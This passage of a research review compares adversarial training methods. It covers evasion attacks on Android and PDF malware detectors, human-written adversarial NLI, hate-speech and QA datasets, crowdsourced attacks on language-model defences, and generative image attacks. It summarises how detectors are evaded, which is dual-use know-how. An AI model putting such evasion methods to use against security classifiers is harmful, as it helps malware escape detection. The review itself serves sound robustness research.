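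These results are strong evidence against relying on one realistic attack, but weaker evidence that artificial examples are better. MalGAN's examples were never turned into PDF files, so the worst failure came from another feature-space attack. To save time, the researchers ran EvadeML on only 40 of the 5,586 malicious training files. Their general procedure attacks all of them, so feature-space training probably had far more examples to learn from. Some of the new attacks, including the one with hexadecimal codes, did not adapt to the detector they faced.

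An attack that adapts can be much harder to withstand, as Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. They tested Android malware detectors trained on feature-space attacks. Each feature was either 0 or 1, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. Gradient attacks tend to produce fractions, and simply rounding these to 0 or 1 can undo much of the attacks' effect. The paper's new attack, σ-binary, looks for changes to few features, rounds the largest changes first and checks after each one whether it has fooled the detector.

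The strongest defence, PAD-SMA, had kept its accuracy above 83% against 15 earlier gradient attacks. σ-binary evaded it 94.6% of the time with unlimited changes and 36.3% of the time with fewer than ten. With unlimited changes, it also evaded two other adversarially trained detectors 99.5% and 96.6% of the time. These results show that withstanding many known attacks is poor evidence that a detector will withstand the next one, even when all the attacks are of the same artificial kind. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not build the altered apps, so the results don't show how many real ones would escape detection.

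Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, argue that malware defenders should stop training on impossible examples. Gradient-based attacks tend to produce features that no program has, and turning them into valid ones takes extra computation and often changes the direction of the attack. Training on impossible examples may even make a detector less robust to real attacks, because adversarial training that strengthens resistance to some kinds of change can weaken resistance to others. They recommend training on the full range of edits that attackers can make, and possibly only on those.

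They tried this on part of a commercial antivirus system that reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, chose one feasible edit at a time until the detector made a mistake. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the agent's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. This is compatible with the PDF results, because Tong and colleagues' EvadeML training was far from covering the full range of possible edits. Both results are consistent with the idea that training on a narrow range of examples protects against only a narrow range of attacks.

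McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, provide the most direct test of this idea, because they compared two attacks that make the same feasible edits. The attacks disguise Android malware by inserting pieces of code taken from harmless apps. APG, based on Pierazzi and colleagues' work, always picks the piece that seems to help most. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to discover which combinations work. In the version used for training detectors, it earns a reward for each step that lowers the detector's confidence that the app is malware:

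$$R = 5\,\bigl(c(s_t) - c(s_{t+1})\bigr)$$

Here $c$ is that confidence, and $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the app's features before and after an insertion. The researchers knew in advance which features each piece of code would add, so they could run the whole process on feature vectors. This avoids much of the work of realistic attacks, since nobody has to build and run an app at every step.

They hardened seven detectors over 15 rounds and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Against detectors trained on APG's examples, APG still succeeded 35.6% of the time and REPLICANT 62.4%. Against detectors trained on REPLICANT's examples, APG succeeded 16.3% of the time and REPLICANT 9.9%. On average, REPLICANT's examples protected better even against APG, although APG's examples did slightly better for two of the seven detectors.

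McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity. APG reuses a small set of code pieces, while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns, and the researchers keep every successful one. Training time may also have mattered, because they doubled REPLICANT's every five rounds to maintain the supply of new examples. Adversarial training somewhat reduced ordinary performance. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score was 80.4 without adversarial training, 77.3 with APG and 74.8 with REPLICANT.

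Training on realistic examples also gives little protection against realistic edits that the detectors have never seen. In another test, the researchers hardened the detectors with feasible examples that used only half of the code pieces. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it had the same half, but 91.3% of the time when it had all of them. Against detectors trained on APG's examples, which were also feasible, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

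Regular updates can help detectors keep up with changing apps, but ordinary updates do little for robustness. McFadden and colleagues simulated three years in which unhardened detectors learned from 400 newly labelled apps each month. Average F1 was 49.8, and REPLICANT with full access to the detector succeeded 98.2% of the time. When they started with hardened detectors and added a round of REPLICANT training to each update, F1 was 49.0 and the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time. The attacker kept the strategy it had learned at the start, so the detectors were not tested against one that was also learning.

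## Adversarial examples written by people

The most useful of the generated inference examples came from a model that imitated people trying to fool a classifier. These people write whole sentences in ordinary language, so their examples are usually naturalistic. Training on these examples makes a model harder for other people to fool in the same way, but the wider benefit is doubtful. In two controlled comparisons, models trained on adversarial data did no better overall than models trained on ordinary data when tested on data from other sources. After 20 rounds of writing and retraining, however, the models trained on adversarial data did clearly better on new examples about passages they had trained on.

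### Write, check, retrain, repeat

ANLI and DynaHate both come from a loop in which people write examples against a live model. In *Adversarial NLI*, one round goes like this:

1. A crowdworker receives a passage and a target label, such as "entailment", and writes a hypothesis that fits the label but might fool the model.
2. The worker immediately sees the probability that the model gives each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
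3. If the model is wrong, at least two other people check the label. The researchers discard examples on which people can't agree.
4. The researchers train a new model on the collected examples and the earlier data, and the next round begins.

One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labelled it neutral.

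The check in step 3 removed about 38% of apparent successes in the first round and about half in each later round, so handwritten examples have validity problems too.

For DynaHate, Vidgen and colleagues used 20 trained annotators instead of a large crowd. From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits that reversed the correct label, for instance by redirecting an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. The annotators made these edits without seeing the model's answers.

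The table shows how often people fooled the model in each round. For ANLI, it counts only errors that other people confirmed.

| Round | ANLI: model fooled (%) | ANLI: average seconds per confirmed error | DynaHate: model fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3 | 199 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 355 | 34.3 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 284 | 27.8 |
| 4 | – | – | 27.7 |

The falling rates don't measure the effect of adversarial training alone. ANLI replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa after the first round, and in the third it added news, fiction and other genres to the Wikipedia passages. On Wikipedia alone, the third-round rate was 6.9%. DynaHate used RoBERTa throughout, but the edits made without feedback may have lowered its later rates. However, its annotators became more skilled with practice, which would hide some of the model's improvement.

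### What each round taught the models

BERT was the target only in ANLI's first round, so it is useful for tracking the effect of later data. The BERT model in the first row of the table was trained only on SNLI and MNLI. It scored zero on round 1, where guessing would score 33%, because that test set consists entirely of examples it had misclassified.

| Adversarial data added | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | MNLI (%) |
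|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| Round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |

Accuracy on each test set rose most when the researchers added the training data from the same round. Training on round 1 raised accuracy on round 3 by only half a point. *Adversarial NLI* also compared training sets of equal size and found that the gains didn't come simply from having more data. When the researchers replaced some of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with ANLI, accuracy on round 3 rose from 27.1% to 42.0%, while accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by at most half a point.

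Some of the improvement may come from patterns in how the workers wrote. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. A version that saw only the hypotheses, not the passages, could not do the task properly but scored nearly as well, at 46.3% and 42.8%. The researchers point out that RoBERTa trained only on ANLI scored about 86% on MNLI, so the data must teach something about inference, but that doesn't explain the small gap on ANLI's own tests.

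Training on ANLI helped on only some tests from other sources. Adding it to RoBERTa's usual training data raised accuracy on a numerical reasoning test from 62.1% to 80.6%. This matches what the workers wrote, since 38% of the first-round examples that the researchers analysed involved numbers or quantities. Accuracy hardly changed on misspelled text (86.2% to 86.3%) or on SNLI-Hard (84.5% to 84.7%). Gabriel and colleagues used SNLI-Hard to judge their 150 inference examples and found no effect. If more than 160,000 human-written examples raise the score by only 0.2 points, the lack of an effect may be due more to the test than to their examples.

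DynaHate's first round was narrow as well. Adding it to the eleven earlier datasets doubled macro F1 on its own test set, from 45 to 90, but lowered the score on round 3 from 66 to 63. The round 3 score rose to 77 only after Vidgen and colleagues added the second round. Small edits that reverse a label may explain much of this gain, because they first appeared in the second round and also make up half of the third.

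Accuracy on HateCheck, which had risen from 60% to 83.5% with the first round, reached 95% with the first three. The improvement on harmless texts was especially large, from 67% to 93%. However, HateCheck is not a fully independent test here, because the second-round annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers, and many of HateCheck's tests target the same weaknesses. Vidgen and colleagues found 21 DynaHate entries that matched HateCheck texts apart from capitals and punctuation.

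In the second round, some annotators found a sentence that fooled the classifier and repeated it with a different group's name each time. Classifiers learn such templates easily, so Vidgen and colleagues banned them. Other annotators wrote unrealistic entries to exploit a weakness on the list. For the last two rounds, the annotators took inspiration from real hateful posts, which they had to alter substantially.

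### A randomised comparison with ordinary questions

Neither project had the same pool of people write ordinary examples for comparison. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) did, in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. In their task, a model answers a question by marking words in a passage. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA (a related model), or ordinary questions with no model involved. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions about the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

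The researchers made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the BERT experiment. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions people had written to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. The third contained ordinary questions. All three sets had the same number of questions about each passage, so the passages can't explain any difference in results.

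The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the reference answer after training on each set, averaged over ten runs. People wrote the questions in the first four rows to fool a model. The last row is the average of the published scores on 11 other test sets, which include news, biomedical and trivia questions.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT (%) | Trained on all attempts to fool BERT (%) | Trained on ordinary questions (%) |
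|---|---|---|---|
| Written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Written against BiDAF, an older model | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP, a test of reasoning about text | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Average of 11 other test sets | 38.3 | 43.0 | 45.7 |

Models trained on adversarial questions did better on adversarial tests but worse on most others than models trained on ordinary questions. Keeping only the successful attempts did more harm than asking people to be adversarial. It reduced scores on the ordinary tests by nearly five points, while the difference between training on all attempts and training on ordinary questions was under three.

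In practice, developers would usually add new questions to data they already have. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by adding questions to a set of 23,100 existing ones. Training on the existing questions alone gave an average of 47.4% on the same 11 test sets. Adding ordinary questions raised the average to 48.4%, while adding all attempts to fool BERT gave 47.1%. Adding only the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.1%.

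One reason may be that people asked about dates and names less, probably because BERT was good at finding them. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. A model trained on the latter therefore gets few examples of a very common kind of question. Some workers also ignored their instructions and wrote puzzles about the passage, such as asking for the number one less than the largest number in it. Such questions are grammatical, but hardly anyone would want to know the answers.

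*Adversarial NLI* reached the opposite conclusion about successful attempts. With equal amounts of data, confirmed errors were much better training examples than unconfirmed ones. But its test sets contain only confirmed errors, which favours training on the same kind of example. Also, nobody had checked the labels of the unconfirmed examples. Kaushik and colleagues, by contrast, had people check about a fifth of the questions and rejected all the work of anyone whose questions failed the check too often.

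The target model also mattered. When people wrote questions to fool ELECTRA, training ELECTRA on those questions gave no advantage over training it on ordinary ones, even when it was tested on the three sets written to fool RoBERTa, BERT and BiDAF.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues never retrained the model people were trying to fool. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether many rounds of retraining would change the result. To keep this affordable, they used only ten passages and two labels, which marked whether or not the hypothesis definitely followed from the passage.

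Three groups of crowdworkers wrote hypotheses at the same time. The first worked without a model, the second tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout, and the third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group had between 104 and 121 people and wrote 550 hypotheses per round for 20 rounds. Other workers checked the labels, leaving about 7,000 examples per group.

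The main test set contained 979 examples about the same ten passages. The researchers and five outside experts wrote them without a model, so the test didn't automatically favour the adversarial data. Crowdworkers got 93.2% of the examples right.

For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate model, but this advantage disappeared as further ordinary examples helped less and less. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained adversary reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. The model trained on data written against the unchanging model scored in between. The best model's lead over each of the other two was statistically significant.

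Retraining probably helps because old tricks stop working. People fooled the unchanging model at a fairly constant rate, so they could keep using what had worked before. The retrained model became harder to fool, and the hypotheses written against it grew longer and more complex. They were also the least similar to one another and contained about 10% more distinct word pairs than ordinary hypotheses.

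Adversarial data also contained fewer shortcuts. A model that saw only the hypotheses could guess 75% of the labels in the ordinary data, but about 70% in either adversarial set. This may be why small adversarial datasets did worse at first, because a model has less to learn from when the examples are hard and have little in common. With enough examples, the variety helps.

Part of the benefit was specific to the kind of model people had attacked. Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same two datasets. It scored 85.8% with the retrained adversary's data and 83.1% with ordinary data, a gap of 2.7 points, which is about half of RoBERTa's.

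This result conflicts less with the question-answering study than it first seems to. On two inference tests with other passages, all three training methods gave about the same accuracy, and none improved on the model Wallace and colleagues started with. Many rounds helped the model cover more of what people might write about ten passages, each with about 700 training examples. Covering inference in general might take the same effort for a far larger range of passages, and the study can't show whether the advantage would hold at that scale.

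### A classifier for injuries in stories

The projects described so far aimed for better average performance. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a classifier that almost never fails. It had to read three sentences of a story and a proposed next sentence, and detect whether the new sentence introduces an injury. A story generator could then discard any sentence the classifier flagged.

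The researchers trained the classifier, a DeBERTa model, on 166,210 labelled story excerpts and then attacked it in three ways. Contractors first wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. GPT-3 paraphrased these, adding 12,514. Finally, contractors wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. The suggestions came from a language model, much as in BAE, but a person decided which to use. The researchers replaced ordinary excerpts with these examples, so the training set stayed the same size.

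Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It also protected against examples people had written to fool earlier versions. Examples that fooled the final version usually fooled the earlier ones too, so the training doesn't seem to have created many new weaknesses.

Adversarial training made no real difference on ordinary excerpts. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a random test set. Misses were rare because Ziegler and colleagues had the classifier flag anything with a score above about 0.2%, a threshold so strict that it rejected roughly a quarter of harmless excerpts from the start. This left little room for adversarial training to reduce misses further.

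The remaining failures that contractors found became milder. In a sample of ten examples that fooled the original classifier, the most serious implied that someone had lost a hand. The most serious against the final version only hinted that a character's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves with different tactics, they found examples with direct injuries that the classifier still missed. The contractors' times may overstate the improvement, because the classifier had trained on contractors' examples and not on those other tactics.

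### What the examples cost

People produce adversarial examples more slowly than automatic attacks do. ANLI's annotators took nearly five minutes on average to produce a confirmed error, about 400 times as long as TextFooler needed per example in the hardening study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues estimated that each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but still considered it better value in the long run. In the question-answering study, workers earned $0.75 for five questions and could double this by fooling the model every time. DynaHate's annotators worked for four months at £16 an hour.

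Much of this cost comes from checking labels, which people still have to do when examples are generated automatically. Ziegler and colleagues kept only paraphrases that the classifier rated harmless, but when people labelled the ones used for training, they found injuries in just 21%, so the classifier had been right about most of them. People found injuries in 46% of the contractors' handwritten examples and 62% of those made with the tool. The researchers also tried to train a language model to attack the classifier by itself, but failed.

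Language models have since become much better at producing natural text. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) used them to write adversarial examples for detectors of machine-generated text. Three people rated how human the texts seemed. They could not reliably distinguish texts written with the help of retrieved material from human writing, but they rated texts from a plain request to the model markedly lower. The raters spoke English as a second language and may have missed some unnatural wording. Even so, naturalness alone is no longer a strong reason to pay human writers.

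The variety of human-written examples may be a better reason to use them. Some projects now collect attacks from far larger crowds than ANLI did. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), 15,448 people wrote 279,675 prompts in a little over five weeks while trying to get past a language model's defences. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) adds machine-written attacks to ones from real use, public datasets and hacking challenges, then retrains a detector on the combined set. The researchers set aside a test set before generating any attacks, so the detector isn't tested on the products of its own training loop.

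### Human-written data and current detectors

Hate speech detectors now also have to handle text written by language models, and training on human examples may not prepare them for it. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) argues that machine-written toxic text often differs from anything in the human-written data used to train classifiers. It also describes adversarial training as reactive, because developers have to repeat it whenever attacks change.

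*HateBench* (2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts from language models and found them weak against attackers who combined such texts with adversarial changes. It recommends regularly adding machine-written examples to the training data. Its results support this insofar as they reveal a weakness in the detectors, but we can't infer from a detector's failure on one kind of text how much training on that text would help elsewhere. DynaHate's first round also exposed many failures, yet training on it did not improve results on the third round.

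Newer systems have the same problem. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated the tests with nine detectors and a new set of generated texts, and found that none could withstand adversarial attacks. One of the newer moderation systems was slightly more robust than its predecessor. However, a language model labelled the new texts, so some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

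It is also becoming harder to know which examples people wrote. *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025) reports that paid data workers are turning to language models to finish their tasks faster. A bonus for every successful attack gives them another reason to use these models, and a dataset labelled "human-written" could then contain the same repeated patterns as a generated one.

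## Natural and artificial adversaries for image classifiers

With images, artificial adversaries no longer have a clear lead at fooling classifiers. Invisible pixel changes fool the classifier they target nearly every time but hardly affect other classifiers. The best generated pictures fool their target about as often and other classifiers much more often. The evidence on training is less favourable to natural examples. Two papers report that training on naturally distorted photographs also protects against pixel attacks, but they tested this with a very weak attack. Stronger tests of similar training found almost no such protection.

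### Four kinds of image adversary

Most research on image adversaries is about the invisible pixel perturbations that attacks such as PGD compute. These adversaries are artificial because a camera would almost never produce their exact patterns.

At the other extreme, some photographs fool classifiers without being altered at all. Hendrycks and colleagues collected such photographs in a dataset called ImageNet-A. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) shows three of them that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, got wrong. ResNet-50 labeled a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow, a snail with a dark shadow as a cockroach, and a power switch as a pay phone. Other classifiers often get the same photographs wrong, probably because they learn the same shortcuts, such as labeling any vehicle near a snowbank as a snowplow.

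Natural changes fall between these extremes. They include blur, noise, faded colours, wavy distortion and occlusion, where something covers part of the picture. Researchers usually add these changes by computer, but the changes imitate what happens to real photographs. An attacker can also use a generative model, a program that produces new images, and search its possible outputs for one that fools the classifier.

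| Kind of adversary | What the attacker can vary | What a "weaker" attack could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | Every pixel, up to a fixed limit | It causes fewer errors at the same limit |
| Image from a generative model | The numbers from which the model makes the image | It has to change those numbers more before the classifier errs |
| Natural change | The strength and position of the blur, wave or occlusion | It causes fewer errors at settings where people still recognise the object |
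| Unaltered photograph | Only the choice of photograph | The classifier gets a smaller share of photographs wrong |

ImageNet-A can't show how often ordinary photographs fool a classifier, because it contains only photographs that have already fooled one.

These measures have no common unit. Pixel distance doesn't work for all of them because a limit on it cannot ensure that two images are naturally similar (*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, 2025). In *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, for example, Gulshad and Smeulders (2021) adjusted several kinds of change until each lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 10 points. The average squared difference between the original and altered pixels was 0.02 for adversarial perturbations, 11.79 for random noise, 18.2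 for blur and 602.61 for waves.

For the same pixel difference, the natural changes are hundreds to tens of thousands of times weaker than the artificial ones. The researchers set all the changes to damage accuracy equally, so by that measure they are equally strong. The claim that natural adversaries are weaker therefore can't be tested on images until it specifies which measure it uses.

### Searching a generative model's latent space

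In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) looked for adversaries that a classifier might plausibly encounter in use. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a network called the generator turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into an image. A second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to make images realistic enough to fool it. They also trained an "inverter" that estimates the latent vector of an existing image.

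With $G$ for the generator, $I$ for the inverter and $f$ for the classifier, the adversary $x^*$ for an image $x$ is

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \underset{\tilde z}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \lVert \tilde z - I(x) \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

In words, the attack looks for the latent vector closest to the original's whose image gets a different label. The basic search goes like this:

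1. Use the inverter to find the latent vector of the original image.
2. Draw 5,000 random vectors from a small range around it.
3. Generate an image from each vector and ask the classifier to label it.
4. If no label changes, widen the range by 0.01 and draw again.
5. Otherwise, keep the label-changing vector closest to the original.

This black-box search continues until it fools the classifier, so the size of the change needed is a more useful measure than the success rate. Zhao and colleagues compared two classifiers of handwritten digits, a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and a neural network called LeNet with 98.71%. Fooling LeNet took larger changes, which they took as a sign that it was more robust. The changes can also be informative. For example, fading the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3.

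The formula compares the classifier's new answer with its old one, not with the correct label. This is a problem in the second image experiment, where a classifier had to tell churches from towers. To turn a "church" into a "tower", the attack sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or changed a tree into a tower. If the altered image now shows a tower, answering "tower" is hardly a mistake. The classifier was also only 71.3% accurate to begin with.

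Searching a latent space gives the attacker less freedom than changing pixels. Zhao and colleagues' digit images have 784 pixels but are generated from latent vectors of only 64 numbers. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes the general argument that if the latent vector has $k$ numbers, the generator's images form a set with at most $k$ dimensions, and a successful attack close to the original may lie outside that set. The paper's attack uses the difference between two generated images as the perturbation, which raises the limit to $2k$ dimensions. The limited number of dimensions is one reason to expect natural attacks to be weaker when they must stay close to a given photograph.

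### On and off the manifold

Most possible combinations of pixels look like static. Researchers call the tiny fraction that look realistic the data manifold, and often picture it as a thin curved surface in a much larger space. Ordinary pixel attacks usually push an image slightly off this surface, while on-manifold attacks move along it to another realistic image that the classifier gets wrong.

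On this view, an on-manifold adversary is an ordinary mistake that someone has found by searching. Training on such examples should therefore improve accuracy on new, unattacked images, while training on off-manifold examples should protect against pixel attacks. Experiments support this division, both on synthetic images, for which researchers know the manifold exactly, and on images of handwritten characters, clothing and celebrity faces. They also suggest that a model could in principle be both accurate and robust to pixel attacks.

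A result for detectors of AI-generated images fits the prediction about accuracy. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025), researchers attacked a detector trained on images from one version of Stable Diffusion. They made one set of adversaries by searching the generator's latent space and others by changing pixels with PGD and two similar attacks. They then trained a new detector on each set and tested how well it generalised. Without adversarial training, the average score was 79.19. Training on the latent-space adversaries raised it to 94.63, while all the pixel attacks gave much smaller gains.

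The comparison supports a version of Gabriel and colleagues' claim about defence, namely that natural adversaries can be the better training data when the goal is to correct errors on ordinary inputs. It measured only generalisation, so it doesn't show that on-manifold training makes a detector harder to attack.

### Training on blurred, warped and covered photographs

In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) made the stronger claim that natural training data also protects against artificial attacks. For each of five datasets, including photographs of birds, cars and animals, they trained some networks on clean images plus images altered by one kind of natural change, and others on clean images plus adversarial examples made with PGD. The natural changes were elastic warping, waves, occlusion by a large dot, noise, altered colour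 saturation and blur. They set the strength of every change, including the adversarial one, so that it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 points.

Training on naturally altered images removed all of the accuracy loss caused by adversarial images of birds and cars. On two other datasets it cut the loss from 10 points to 2 or 3, and on CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial images improved. Training on PGD examples made the networks worse at recognising naturally altered images, and in some cases doubled the accuracy loss.

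Gulshad and Smeulders repeated the comparison on six datasets in 2021. Natural training again recovered accuracy on adversarial images. PGD training still made classifiers worse at handling natural changes on the four datasets with many similar categories, such as bird species, but it gave some protection on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, whose ten categories are broad.

These findings contradict earlier work by Laugros, Caplier and Ospici. According to Gulshad and colleagues, the three researchers found in 2019 that natural training did not protect against adversarial images, and that adversarial training made no difference to natural ones. Gulshad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fact that they themselves made every kind of change equally damaging.

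That practice is also the main weakness of both papers. The test attack was the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, with ten steps. Ten steps could greatly reduce an ordinary network's accuracy, but the researchers shrank the permitted change until accuracy fell by only 10 points. The average squared difference was 0.02. If that figure uses the same 0–255 scale as the others, a typical pixel changed by about 0.14 of a brightness level. PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 often allow changes of up to 8 levels, and saving the image with whole-number pixel values might erase a change of 0.14.

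The scores under attack also look too good. In one test, Gulshad and Smeulders trained a CIFAR-10 network on four natural changes together. The attack lowered its accuracy by only a quarter of a point, from about 94.8% to 94.6%. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model reached only 46% under strong attacks. It's much more likely that the newer test was easy than that training on changes like warping and noise solved the problem.

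The papers do not make clear whether the researchers ran the attack again on each retrained network or reused images made for the ordinary one, which would be an even easier test. The researchers also measured every loss in accuracy against the ordinary network's clean accuracy. PGD training lowered clean accuracy on most datasets, so some of those networks' apparent weakness to natural changes may be this general loss. The results show that natural training can preserve or improve clean accuracy, which agrees with the manifold view, but they are poor evidence that it protects against a determined attacker.

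### Attacks that the model has not trained on

A better test uses several attacks at several strengths. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called ImageNet-UA, which measures whether an image classifier can withstand attacks that its developers did not use in training. Four of its six attacks warp the image, add fog, add snow, or cover it with a striped texture called Gabor noise. Of the other two, one changes the data in a compressed JPEG image, and the other limits the total pixel change in a way that favours altering few pixels.

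These fog and snow patterns are adversarial, unlike the random natural changes in Gulshad and colleagues' experiments. The attack adjusts the direction and brightness of the snowflakes, for example, to make the classifier err. Random fog and snow barely affected the classifiers, but the optimised versions caused confident mistakes, even though the optimised snow was lighter. The strength of a natural-looking change therefore depends largely on whether it has been optimised.

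ImageNet-UA scores a model $M$ against an attack $A$ by comparing it with models that trained on that attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$ are six strengths of attack $A$, and Acc is the model's accuracy at each. ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ achieved at that strength. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as models trained against $A$. The overall score is the average UAR across the six attacks.

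Testing attacks at several strengths matters because a model that resists a mild attack can fail against a stronger one. One model trained on pixel perturbations seemed to resist slight warping but failed when the warping was stronger. Setting every attack to lower accuracy by 10 points, as Gulshad and colleagues did, would miss this kind of failure.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 models against eight attacks and tested them with attacks of 200 steps. They also tested classifiers trained on randomly altered photographs but no adversarial examples. Of the two kinds of pixel training in the table, $L_\infty$ training limits the change to any single pixel, and $L_2$ training limits the combined size of all the changes. The two groups of models learned from different amounts of data, so each model is best compared with the ordinary one in its own group.

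| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against $L_\infty$ pixel attacks | Average score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 categories** | | | |
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, up to 4 levels | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, up to 32 levels | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, best setting | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together, best setting | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |
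| **1,000 categories** | | | |
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Random changes of artistic style | 94.6 | 2.9 | 14.6 |
| Random noise on patches | 93.6 | 4.5 | 16.2 |
| AugMix, a mixture of random alterations | 95.1 | 6.1 | 23.2 |

Random alterations gave almost no protection against pixel attacks. AugMix, the best of these methods, raised the score only from 2.7 to 6.1, while $L_\infty$ training could raise it above 80. AugMix differs from training on waves or occlusion, so this doesn't replicate the experiments by Gulshad and colleagues. Still, it is what one would expect if their natural training had protected only against very small perturbations. Training on more real photographs didn't help much either. Using about a billion images raised another classifier's score against $L_\infty$ attacks from 2.5 to 3.0 and its average on the unseen attacks from 13.4 to 19.0.

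Training on pixel perturbations improved robustness to the other attacks much more than the papers by Gulshad and colleagues would suggest. The best $L_2$ model improved substantially against every unseen attack except fog. The two sets of results are compatible because optimised snow and random snow are different tests. A model trained to resist deliberate attacks may handle optimised snow better but make more mistakes on mildly altered photographs because its clean accuracy is lower. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the $L_2$ model's clean accuracy was about ten points below the ordinary model's.

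As the pixel change permitted in training rose from 4 levels to 32, the $L_\infty$ models improved against $L_\infty$ attacks but got worse against the unseen ones. Combining $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ training took twice the computation and gained only 0.2 points on the unseen attacks. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that even among pixel attacks, robustness falls sharply when the test limits pixel changes in a different way from the training. As with the malware detectors, protection depended heavily on how closely the test attacks resembled those used in training.

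### Adversaries from diffusion models

Newer attacks replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image emerges. Collins and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to imitate the shortcuts behind natural mistakes. To get a burger that a classifier labels as a banana, their method, NatADiff, steers the image towards both "burger" and "banana and burger", so that it picks up some banana-like features. At each step, it changes the current image $x_t$ according to

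$$-\frac{1}{\beta(t)}\Bigl[\epsilon(x_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_{y} + \mu\,\rho\, v_{y \cap \tilde y}\Bigr] + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(\tilde y \mid x_t)$$

Here $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the image, and $\beta(t)$ is the noise level at step $t$. The term $v_y$ steers towards the true class $y$ (burger), and $v_{y\cap\tilde y}$ steers towards a mixture of the true class and the target class $\tilde y$ (banana). The number $\mu$ sets how much weight the mixture gets, and $\omega$ and $\rho$ set the strength of each kind of steering. The last term uses the attacked classifier's gradient, with strength $s$, to make "banana" more likely.

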